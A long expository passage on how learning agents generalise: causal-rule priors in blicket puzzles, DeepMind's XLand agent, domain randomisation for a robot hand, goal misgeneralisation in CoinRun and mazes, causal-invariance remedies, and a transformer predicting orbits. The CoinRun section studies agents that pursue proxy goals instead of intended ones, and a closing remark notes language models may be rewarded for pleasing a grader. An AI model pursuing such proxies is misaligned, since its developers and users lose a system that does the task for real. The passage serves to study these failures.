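GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that language models may have inherited their preference for OR from human writing. The models' resemblance to adults fits this explanation but does not establish it. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested more than 20 models on psychology questions about two causes of the same effect, and most did not share two biases that people show. If models do inherit such biases from text, they inherit only some of them.

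Some of the preference could also come from training problems. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025), which is about training models to reason, includes a blicket puzzle among its examples. In this puzzle, a grey rubber cylinder lights the detector by itself, so the rule cannot require two blickets. If most puzzles of this kind follow an OR rule, training on them would strengthen the expectation of OR.

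Expecting one kind of rule more than another is not in itself a mistake, whatever the source of the expectation. A member of the 2014 research team writes in The Conversation's *Believe your eyes* that expectations should help when events match past experience and can mislead in unusual situations. It is harder to decide which rules are unusual. Kosoy and colleagues note that a lamp needs a switch in the right position, a power supply and a working bulb, which is an AND rule. But most lamps people encounter are already plugged in and have working bulbs, so the switch seems to be enough.

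It is also unclear which prior a neutral designer should choose. For three objects, Kosoy and colleagues count seven possible OR structures but only four AND structures, because their AND rule needs at least two blickets. OR is therefore 64% likely if every structure has the same probability, but 50% likely if the two rules do.

The harm a bias does depends on how easily the learner can test it. Suppose a learner considers OR nine times as likely as AND, and the machine fails to light up one time in ten when it should. Neither object A nor object B lights the machine alone, but the two together do. If the machine never failed, these results would rule out OR. Because it sometimes fails, A might be the only blicket, and the machine might have failed when A was on it alone.

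If the learner divides its belief in OR equally among three cases (only A is a blicket, only B is, or both are), Bayes' rule now gives AND a probability of 61%. Testing each object alone once more, with the same results, raises this to 94%. A learner that began with equal belief in the two rules would have reached 93% after the first three tests. The strong preference for OR therefore adds two tests, which matters little on a toy machine but may matter a lot where each test is slow, expensive or dangerous. The preference does much more harm if the learner sees A and B light the machine together, takes this as confirmation of OR, and never tries either object alone.

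## Simulators that vary the world: XLand and a robot hand

The agents that failed on unfamiliar locks and blickets had trained on a handful of cases, so they may have failed because their training lacked variety. A simulator can generate billions of different tasks or physical conditions. DeepMind used one to vary the rules of a game, and OpenAI used another to vary the physics around a robot hand. In both projects, the designers set the agent's prior by choosing what to vary and how widely, because training frequencies act as prior probabilities.

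### Worlds, games and hidden rules

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) in a three-dimensional simulator called XLand 2.0. Each task combines a world with a game. The world consists of the terrain, the objects on it and the starting positions. The game consists of a goal, such as holding a black cube, and a set of production rules. When a rule's condition is met, the objects in the condition vanish and the rule's products appear. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube whenever they come within a metre of each other.

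AdA receives first-person camera images and a coded description of the goal and the rules. A task can hide parts of this description, such as which objects a rule needs, or hide the rules entirely. AdA receives a reward for every moment the goal is met, so reaching the goal sooner brings more reward.

Each trial lasted between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world returned to its starting state. In training, an episode consisted of one to six trials of the same task. AdA kept its memory between trials and lost it only at the end of the episode, so it could use what it learned from a mistake in the first trial during the second.

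To create a game, the generator picks a goal and a chain of one to four rules that produces the objects in the goal. It then adds as many as ten distracting objects and some dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce only useless ones. Without dead ends, an agent could learn to trigger every rule it came across. The rule language allows at least 10⁴⁰ tasks. Bauer and colleagues drew a pool of 25 billion tasks from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games.

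### Curriculum, memory and distillation

Most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn much from, so the researchers tried two ways of selecting better ones. The simpler method compared AdA's scores with those of a policy that did nothing, and kept a task only if the scores differed and AdA had not already mastered it. The other method, prioritised level replay, kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of its best possible score, estimating the shortfall from errors in AdA's predictions of its own future reward. Only errors in the last trial counted, because large errors are expected while an agent is still exploring. Both methods worked much better than drawing tasks uniformly, and the researchers used prioritised level replay to train the main agent.

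A curriculum also changes the prior, because it changed how often AdA trained on each kind of task the generator produced. Someone who inspected only the generator would therefore be misled about what AdA had learned to expect.

AdA's memory was a transformer that could look back over 1,800 time steps, just enough for six of the longest trials. An ordinary recurrent network of the same overall size failed to adapt. Adding attention, which let the recurrent network look up particular moments from its past, closed most of the gap.

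Large networks also needed help at the start of training. For the first four billion steps, AdA learned both from reward and by matching the action probabilities of a smaller agent, a method called distillation. Without distillation, a network with 265 million transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million, but with distillation the larger network did better.

### Finding the right pair

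In one of the test tasks, Wrong Pair Disappears, the player must hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and the other destroys objects needed to make it. The player also has a limited view and cannot climb back up some drops.

When AdA had only one or two trials, it tried different combinations of objects and either made the cube or reached a dead end. With more trials, it collected the right objects more directly and combined them correctly. In the last of eight trials, it scored almost as well as a copy of AdA trained further on the hand-written test tasks.

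Training could not have taught AdA which pair to combine. But AdA could expect from training that some combination would produce the cube, that others might do irreversible damage, and that the rules would be the same after each reset. It had also learned to experiment and then repeat what worked. These expectations and this strategy carried over to a task whose details were new.

AdA's strategy may not have been the best one. AdA was given the number of trials in advance, and an ideal explorer might sacrifice some reward in the first of eight trials to learn more. But AdA's first-trial scores were nearly identical whether it had one trial or eight. Bauer and colleagues suggest that making no such sacrifice may be the best approach in XLand, or that training discouraged it by rewarding every trial and discounting later rewards.

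### Results on new tasks

The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator. On over 80% of these tasks, AdA's last-trial score improved when it was given more trials, and the largest gain came from the second trial. Scores kept rising up to 13 trials, although training episodes had at most six. On a single trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at first attempts.

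Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. When the researchers raised the training limit to 24 trials and extended the memory, agents kept improving through episodes of more than half an hour. The extra memory helped only alongside the longer training episodes.

To compare AdA with people, the researchers had 100 players attempt 30 hand-written tasks after each completing 23 practice tasks. People and AdA both improved with more trials, and AdA improved at least as steeply on most tasks, though network delays may have lowered the players' scores. AdA also solved a task that people could not, combining eight objects on a high plateau without knocking them off. The comparison covers only how quickly people and AdA adapted to a new task, after AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps in XLand.

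Agents trained on the more varied pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million, especially on the tasks they found hardest, and larger networks benefited more. Scores also rose as networks grew from 6 million to 265 million transformer parameters and as memory length increased from 600 to 4,200 steps. Both effects were stronger when agents had more trials. For a fixed amount of computing, however, the best network had about 57 million transformer parameters.

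The variety of worlds mattered as well as the number of tasks. In one experiment, the researchers trained some agents in 4,000 varied worlds and others in one empty room with 5,000 arrangements of objects. For agents trained in the empty room, scores fell when the network grew beyond 42 million transformer parameters. For those trained in the varied worlds, scores were still rising at 75 million, the largest size compared. The two groups had learned from different teachers during distillation, which might account for part of the difference.

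### What the new tasks shared with training

No game in the main test had appeared in training, and the terrain layouts were also new. But the tests used the same three colours, four basic shapes and small set of relations, such as "near" and "touching", as in training. The rule format, physics and controls were also the same. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, the test games were new samples from the same generator. The hand-written tasks were further from training but still used the same rule language. EMPA, the game-playing agent with built-in rules, similarly depended on a hand-made language, although AdA had to learn how to discover rules.

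In a hand-written task called Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but touching or lifting either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. People could solve the task, but AdA failed even after a human expert took control for the first trial and demonstrated the solution. Similar demonstrations helped on some simpler tasks. Tasks like Spacer Tool were extremely rare in training, and the researchers suspect it was too different from what AdA had trained on.

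Another pair of tasks revealed an unintended bias. Both used the same world, with a black cube on the left and a yellow cube on the right. AdA did worse when the goal was the yellow cube because it tended to head for the black one. It may have acquired a bias towards black cubes or towards objects on the left, and these tasks don't distinguish between the two. One demonstration was enough to correct the bias, and AdA went to the yellow cube in the next trial, although a demonstration was not enough to teach it to use a tool.

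### A prior over physics

Moving from a simulator to a physical machine changes the generator itself. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network entirely in simulation to manipulate the cube with a five-fingered hand, then used it to control a real hand. Existing software worked out which faces to turn. The network had to flip the cube to bring the right face to the top and rotate that face by 90 degrees, without dropping the cube.

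Their method, domain randomisation, gives the simulator different physical settings in each episode. If λᵢ is one setting, such as the size of the cube, then the simulator draws all d settings from

P(λ₁, …, λ_d) = ∏ U(λᵢ; lowᵢ, highᵢ)

where U is a uniform distribution between the two limits. This is a prior over physics. By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with about 9.8 on Earth.

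In earlier work, the researchers had chosen the limits of each range by hand. Automatic domain randomisation starts with a single value for each setting, based on measurements of the real robot. It repeatedly chooses one setting, fixes it at one end of its range, draws the others at random and counts how many goals the network achieves. After 240 such tests of the same limit, it widens the range slightly if the average is 20 or more and narrows it if the average is 10 or less. The prior therefore broadens only when the network performs well enough, although designers still have to decide which settings to include.

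Akkaya and colleagues added small networks with random weights to account for effects missing from the simulator. These networks interfered with the hand's movements and pushed the cube. They worked better than networks trained to make the hand fail, which the researchers attribute to the greater diversity of the random disturbances.

### Automatic and hand-tuned ranges

The researchers compared ranges on a simpler task, in which the hand had to rotate a solid block into a series of target positions. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The table gives the average number of successes per trial, for 500 simulated trials and for ten real ones. The widths are geometric averages across settings, calculated from the paper's entropy figures. The width given for the hand-tuned ranges is an upper limit, so the automatic ranges may have been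 wider relative to them than the table shows.

| Training ranges | Average width | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 1.0 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 1.2 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 1.6 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 1.9 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 2.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the networks trained on the hand-tuned and large automatic ranges, because they had the same design and training time. They did about equally well in simulation, but the network trained on automatic ranges did far better on the real hand. The simulated test used the hand-tuned ranges, so a good score was weak evidence that a network would work on a machine whose properties fell outside them.

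An earlier network trained with the hand-tuned ranges averaged 18.8 successes on the original setup, but only 4.0 after the researchers modified the hand and its surroundings. Only the XXL network clearly beat the original 18.8. The XL and XXL networks had also trained for longer and with more computing power, so wider ranges do not explain all of their advantage.

The Rubik's cube test was a fixed sequence of 43 moves (26 rotations and 17 flips) that scrambled a solved cube, which is as hard physically as solving it. The network with hand-tuned ranges completed an average of 1.8 moves, and one with automatic ranges and similar training averaged 3.8. The XXL network, which had trained for months, averaged 26.8. In ten trials, it completed at least half the sequence six times and the whole sequence twice. If every move had the same independent chance of success, finishing all 43 moves 20%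 of the time would require a success rate of about 96% per move.

Those results depended on sensors inside the cube that measured the angles of its faces. When the network got this information from cameras instead, it completed half the sequence in two of ten trials and never completed all of it.

### How the network adjusts to a particular hand

The network that controlled the hand had a recurrent memory. When the hand pushed a cube, the network could use the cube's movement to infer its size, friction and other properties, and adjust the hand's next movements without changing the network's weights. Akkaya and colleagues expected this ability to develop once the simulated conditions were too varied for the network to memorise a solution for each one.

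The researchers tested the idea in simulation, where they knew the true settings. Over 10,000 trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which averaged about four seconds. The network slowed down and then recovered when they wiped its memory partway through a trial, and also when they changed the physics but left its memory intact.

They also trained a small auxiliary network to predict from the controller's internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy rose from near chance to more than 80% within a few seconds. For the mass of the Rubik's cube, accuracy was only 50% to 60%, perhaps because the hand moved the cube slowly and mass made little difference. These results alone are limited evidence that the controller had learned to infer physics, because even an untrained recurrent network can preserve information about its past,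 as Mikulik and colleagues found. The slowdown after the memory wipe is stronger evidence, because it shows that the controller used what it had stored.

On the real hand, the researchers noticed that the network seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, when the network had not yet gathered much information, but they did not measure this. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several flips and rotations under each condition, though the paper gives no success rates.

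A more precise simulated test disabled a finger joint. The network gradually adapted but never did as well as with an intact hand. When the joint failed partway through a trial, performance also stayed slightly below that in trials where the joint was broken from the start. The network may have kept relying on what it had inferred before the failure, or it may have had less time to learn about the fault. The main physical settings stayed the same throughout each training episode, so training did little to reward detecting sudden changes.

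### Calibrating the simulator

Engineers can also try to make a simulator match reality instead of varying it, but this failed badly for the vision network that estimated the cube's position and orientation from camera images. When trained on simulated images without randomisation, the network had an average orientation error of about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. Randomising the lighting, colours and camera positions raised the error in simulation to 6.5 degrees but reduced the error on real images to 7.8 degrees.

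Careful modelling of the hand's physics was still important. In the original simulator, the last two joints of each finger bent by roughly the same amount, but on the real hand the joint nearer the palm bent first. The researchers added simulated tendons and pulleys to reproduce this, and adjusted other settings to match recordings of the real hand. On a simplified cube with two moving parts, the real robot's average number of successful rotations rose from 4.8 to 14.3, with ten trials for each simulator.

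Varying the cube's mass or friction would not have corrected the order in which the joints bent. In causal terms, domain randomisation varies a model's parameters but does not add a missing mechanism. Legged robots have had the same problem. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a four-legged robot for which randomisation was not enough until engineers improved the model of its motors. Another group replaced its motor model with a network trained on real measurements, and controllers trained in the resulting simulator worked on the real robot immediately.

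Wide ranges also have a cost. Suppose that the best grip force is an unknown m, uniformly distributed between μ − w and μ + w, and that the penalty for using force f is (f − m)². Without information about m, the best choice is f = μ, with an average penalty of

E[(μ − m)²] = w²/3

Doubling the range therefore quadruples the penalty. A network that can infer m avoids most of this penalty, but it needs time to gather evidence. If the true value lies a distance d outside the range, an ideal learner that settles on the nearest limit still incurs a penalty of d², however much evidence it has. The same problem arises with the coin that lands heads 90% of the time when training has allowed at most 60%.

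Wide ranges can also slow training. Akkaya and colleagues found that networks trained with fixed ranges learned most slowly when the ranges were widest. They suspect that if the task is hard enough and the ranges are very wide, a network might never succeed often enough to begin learning. Automatic widening avoids this by starting with conditions the network can manage.

### Simulated training in 2025 and 2026

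Robot engineers now combine randomisation, calibration and memory-based adaptation, with especially good results for walking. A transformer described by He and Xu was trained in varied simulations and then controlled a humanoid robot as it walked outdoors, without further training. In a 2025 study, controllers trained on about 1,000 simulated body designs transferred to two real robots, one four-legged and one humanoid, whose designs were not among those used in training. Another 2025 system, ASAP, used a humanoid's real movements to learn a correction for its simulator, then trained further in the corrected version.

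Designers can also delegate some of their choices to a language model. A system called DrEureka used one to write rewards and randomisation ranges, and its results matched those of human-designed versions. For vision, researchers can reconstruct real scenes inside a simulator. In one set of real tasks, robots trained in such reconstructions succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 97.5% for robots trained on real data.

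Touch and soft materials remain difficult, because simulators model contact poorly and a robot cannot see how stretchy a cloth is. In a 2018 experiment with randomised simulations, a real robot arm succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task, but only 40% on diagonal folding and 47% on hanging. He and Xu judge that changing what is transferred, such as to a simple flinging motion, has helped more than randomising the simulations more heavily, although the experiments differ too much to rank. Evidence for robot transfer in general is also limited. Of the 185 papers whose main claims they graded, 145 isolated the effect of what was transferred, but only 15 of these also reported how much results varied. They found no independent replication that met their definition.

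Learned simulators are beginning to replace some hand-built ones. *RoboScape-R* (2025) proposes training robots inside a world model that has learned from many recorded scenes to predict the next image after each action. Designers then don't have to specify the physics of every scene, but an agent may learn the world model's mistakes. He and Xu recommend first checking whether such models correctly predict the consequences of actions.

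Language models can simulate environments in text. *Agent-World* (2026) describes automatically built environments in which agents practise using software tools. Training in them improved results across 23 benchmarks, and more diverse environments produced larger gains. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model simulated 4,000 environments of a kind absent from its training. Agents that practised in them gained 4.3 and 7.1 points on two benchmarks. The gains were smaller when the simulator had too little detail about the starting situation.

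Other agents in the same project trained in entirely fictional worlds and then did better at searching for real information. The facts they had learned were invented, so the improvement presumably came from search strategies or general expectations about how information fits together.

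## CoinRun: when a regularity of the training levels is mistaken for the goal

AdA's habit of heading for the black cube did little harm, because one demonstration corrected it. In CoinRun, a video game from the Procgen suite, a similar habit can replace the intended goal. The agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and dodges enemies. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the episode. The terrain and hazards differ from level to level, but in the standard game the coin is always at the right-hand end.

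### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still coped with the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

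An agent that runs to the end of each level touches many coins by accident, so its score means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent trained in the same way, and it got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right, without looking at the level, got it in 55.5%. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

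Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same failure with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Making the coin invisible barely changed their agents' reward. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than agents that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, failures fell sharply, and more random placement reduced them further. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

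### What the agents pursued instead

"Move right" describes what the CoinRun agent had learned better than "reach the end" does. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Another part of the agent, which estimates future reward and guides training, had learned a different substitute for the intended goal. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

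The researchers found similar substitutes in mazes. Agents trained to reach cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a larger region during training helped, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake is debatable, since nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

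Agents can learn a substitute for the goal even if the two don't match perfectly during training. One game rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which required a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In later levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that kept pursuing a substitute goal even while it was losing points. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe every penalty. In training, it had never had a reason to treat penalties as evidence against its partner.

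### Why reward could not settle the matter

The skill carried over because the terrain varied between training levels. An agent that memorised a sequence of jumps would have failed on the next level, so reward favoured a general ability to cross terrain. The coin, however, was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end therefore earned the same reward, and the agent could not determine the intended goal from the rewards.

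A small calculation shows what changes when some coins move. Suppose one agent always reaches the coin, and another always runs to the end and touches half of the randomly placed coins on the way. If a share α of the training levels has a randomly placed coin, the first agent's average reward is higher by

10 × α × (1 − 0.5) = 5α

| Share of levels with random coins | Levels the end-runner fails, out of 100,000 | Difference in average reward |
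|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 500 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 5.00 |

If no training levels have randomly placed coins, moving right and seeking the coin earn the same reward however long training lasts, so which one the agent learns depends on the network's inductive bias. Moving right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin and working out a route to it. When 2% of levels have randomly placed coins, the difference in reward is only a hundredth of the maximum, but this was enough to change what the CoinRun agents learned.

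It may not be enough elsewhere, because training rarely finds the best policy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse training that stops within some distance ε of the best average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that such training can still produce an agent that fully pursues the wrong goal if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is at most ε. In the example above, the end-runner loses only half the reward on levels with random coins, so with an ε of 0.01, training could still produce it when up to 2% of levels have random coins.

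The theorem shows only that the failure is possible, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues also observed it in their own experiments. In a maze with cheese usually in one corner, and in a version of the keys-and-chests game, agents pursued the wrong goal unless about 10% or more of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

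### Searching for the levels that matter

Designers can randomise the coin's position only if they have noticed that it is constant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose having an adversary choose training levels to maximise the agent's regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the best possible policy's. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin is not at the end, so the adversary selects more of those levels. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret will also come within ε of the best possible reward in deployment. This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

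The practical versions include a form of prioritised level replay, which had also helped to train AdA. Agents trained with each of the adversarial methods tested learned the right goal when the cheese was usually in the corner but elsewhere in 1% of the generated levels. The strongest method, which could also edit levels and had access to the best possible score on each, succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

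Without that knowledge, the method had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score so far. In the keys-and-chests game, agents rarely scored well by chance on the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated regret on those levels and did worse than ordinary random training. If the generator never produces a distinguishing level, the adversary can find one only by editing other levels. The reward must also be correct on these unusual levels, which designers may not have considered when they wrote the reward.

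### Keeping only relations that hold everywhere

A more general remedy comes from the theory of causation. Unless something intervenes on a variable directly, its relation to its full set of direct causes should stay the same in every environment. Other correlations may change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this into a procedure for finding causes. For every set S of candidate causes of a target Y, the procedure fits

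Y = μ + γ · X_S + noise

and tests whether the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise are the same in all environments. It discards the sets that fail and reports only the variables that all the remaining sets share.

Suppose the target is the reward in CoinRun, and the candidate causes are touching the coin and reaching the end of the level. In levels with the coin at the end, both coincide with a reward of 10 points. In levels with the coin elsewhere, touching it still earns 10 points but reaching the end earns none, so reaching the end fails the test by itself. If the coin is at the end in every environment, each candidate passes as a set by itself. These two sets have no variable in common, so the procedure reports no cause. This avoids a false conclusion, but someone still has to vary the coin's position before the method can find the right cause.

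The procedure also assumes that no environment intervenes on the target itself and, in its main form, that no hidden variable influences both the target and its candidate causes. Most of Peters and colleagues' results are for linear relations. The environments need not be controlled experiments, and researchers don't have to know which variables changed between them.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. The paper considers environments that look different but share the same underlying states, rules and rewards, like a room seen from different camera angles. An agent needs to know more than the direct causes of its current reward. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the reward depends on position and angle, but future positions and angles also depend on velocities. The method therefore finds the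 causes of the reward, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

Zhang and colleagues gave an agent misleading extra inputs that copied the true state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in another. They also added noise to the true readings, which made the agent more likely to rely on the copies. When the multiplier changed to 3 at test, their method lost much less performance than ordinary training on both environments together. But the version that selects variables exactly is limited to linear relations, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. The neural-network version avoids these limits but does not guarantee that the network keeps only the causes.

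### Does the causal remedy beat ordinary training?

Restricting a model to causal features often does not make it predict better in new domains. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 tasks, such as predicting income or a diabetes diagnosis, on data from different places or groups of people. They used existing research to select the features that almost certainly influenced the outcome. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models that used only the selected ones, in both the training domains and new ones. The accuracy of the models with every feature also dropped no more in the new domains than that of the causal models.

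Methods that automatically search for invariant relations did no better. The best known, invariant risk minimisation, learns features for which the same predictor works best in every training environment. It typically performed about as well as ordinary models that used only the selected causes. Nastl and Hardt also cite a 2020 comparison on images in which no method designed for new domains consistently beat ordinary training. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) notes that features learned by invariant risk minimisation can include non-causal ones, which may be one reason for these results.

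In theory, predicting from causes alone gives the smallest worst-case error when the features can undergo arbitrarily large interventions and the mechanism that produces the target stays fixed. Under smaller changes, a model that also uses effects of the target may predict better. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, for example, so blood pressure helps to predict diabetes wherever that relation holds. Leaving it out protects the model if the relation changes, but makes its predictions less accurate if it doesn't.

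Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these datasets did not meet the theory's assumptions. They examined the three with the largest advantage for models that used all features. Many of the supposed causes had relations to the outcome that changed considerably between domains, perhaps because of hidden variables, while many non-causal features had stable ones. They also constructed an example in which the causal model wins:

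y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. If x and r are independent and both the noise and b · r have a variance of 1, the average squared errors are:

| Value of s at test | Model using only x | Model using all features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

In this case, the non-causal relation has to lose more than half its strength before ignoring it improves predictions. CoinRun is a favourable case for the causal approach because moving the coin completely breaks the relation between the end of the level and the reward. In many of Nastl and Hardt's datasets, the non-causal relations hardly weakened.

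Designers can also use causal knowledge as a preference instead of a strict filter. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it constructs new features for a predictor. Under artificial shifts that left the causal mechanisms intact, its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as the performance of the strongest correlation-based methods. It also kept 91% to 95% of its original performance on real data from other US states and a later year. This second test is fairer because nobody had arranged for the mechanisms to stay the same.

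### Keeping more than one goal open

If the training rewards fit two goals, an agent can keep both as hypotheses. Armstrong and colleagues first trained an agent on levels with the coin at the end, then had it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and no reward. Their algorithm compared the new images with those from training and formed two hypotheses about what had earned the reward, in effect "get the coin" and "go to the right".

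An agent that pursued the average of the two goals got the coin in 65.4% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for an agent with ordinary training. In another version, a person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and chose the right hypothesis. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. Both agents had an advantage over the ordinary one because they had seen images from the new conditions. The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary and the paper gives little detail about how it forms hypotheses.

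Shah and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which an agent defers to people when the goals that fit its training would lead to different actions. They warn that an agent may ask too often if it requires all of these goals to lead to the same action, while one that averages over the goals depends heavily on its prior.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes that agents who set their own targets should learn to reject unreachable ones. This could prevent some failures, but it would not help in CoinRun, where the wrong target is easy to reach.

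### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Ideally, a designer would know in advance which substitute an agent is likely to adopt. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in mazes. Most trained on one object and then another. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including new colours and shapes, in 100 mazes per pair.

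The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. In 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents had favoured colour in their one test of this kind. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

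Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object changes these values until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose this level is 4, all values start at 0, and colour and shape are equally easy to learn. Training on a black cross raises "black" and "cross" to 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, "cross" already contributes 2, so "red" and "cross" gain only 1 each. The black cross is now worth 5 and the red cross 4, so the agent would still prefer its old goal to its new one.

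In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives tested. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

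These experiments used one type of network, one learning algorithm and small mazes. Large language models are trained in more stages and on much more varied tasks, and they may get the same reward for pleasing a grader as for doing a task well.

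## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

Correct predictions, like the training rewards in CoinRun, can be consistent with more than one rule. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of the planets from the shape of their orbits, which are ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from his law of gravity, which also applies to tides and falling stones. Both accounts give nearly the same positions for the planets, so we can't tell from accurate predictions alone which one a network has learned.

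### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had one to ten planets, and the masses and orbits varied. The network learned to predict the next positions of the star and planets from their earlier positions, given at regular intervals. It predicted each coordinate by choosing one of 7,000 bins, much as a language model chooses a word from its vocabulary. Each bin was about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun).

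On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that they accounted for all of the variation. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that every planet stays where it is.

The researchers then asked for something that Kepler's account does not contain, the force on a planet. By Newton's law of gravity, two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with the force

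F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it further, on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions and got a different formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), in which the force rises and falls as the distance grows.

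All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. Its predictions probably followed no simple law, and the search found a different poor fit each time rather than five laws the network had learned. As a check, Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the two most similar training cases. The search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

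That method had an advantage over the network, which had to infer the masses. A heavy planet and a light one with the same position and velocity follow nearly the same path, so an orbit reveals little about the planet's own mass. The fine-tuning data included two true forces from every test system to supply the missing information, but the network could use them only by storing something about each system in its weights.

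Another experiment avoided most of this difficulty. The researchers trained a new network on pairs of bodies with masses from the same range, with positions measured from each pair's centre of mass. The heavier body moves less, so the ratio of the masses can be calculated from the positions. The search still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

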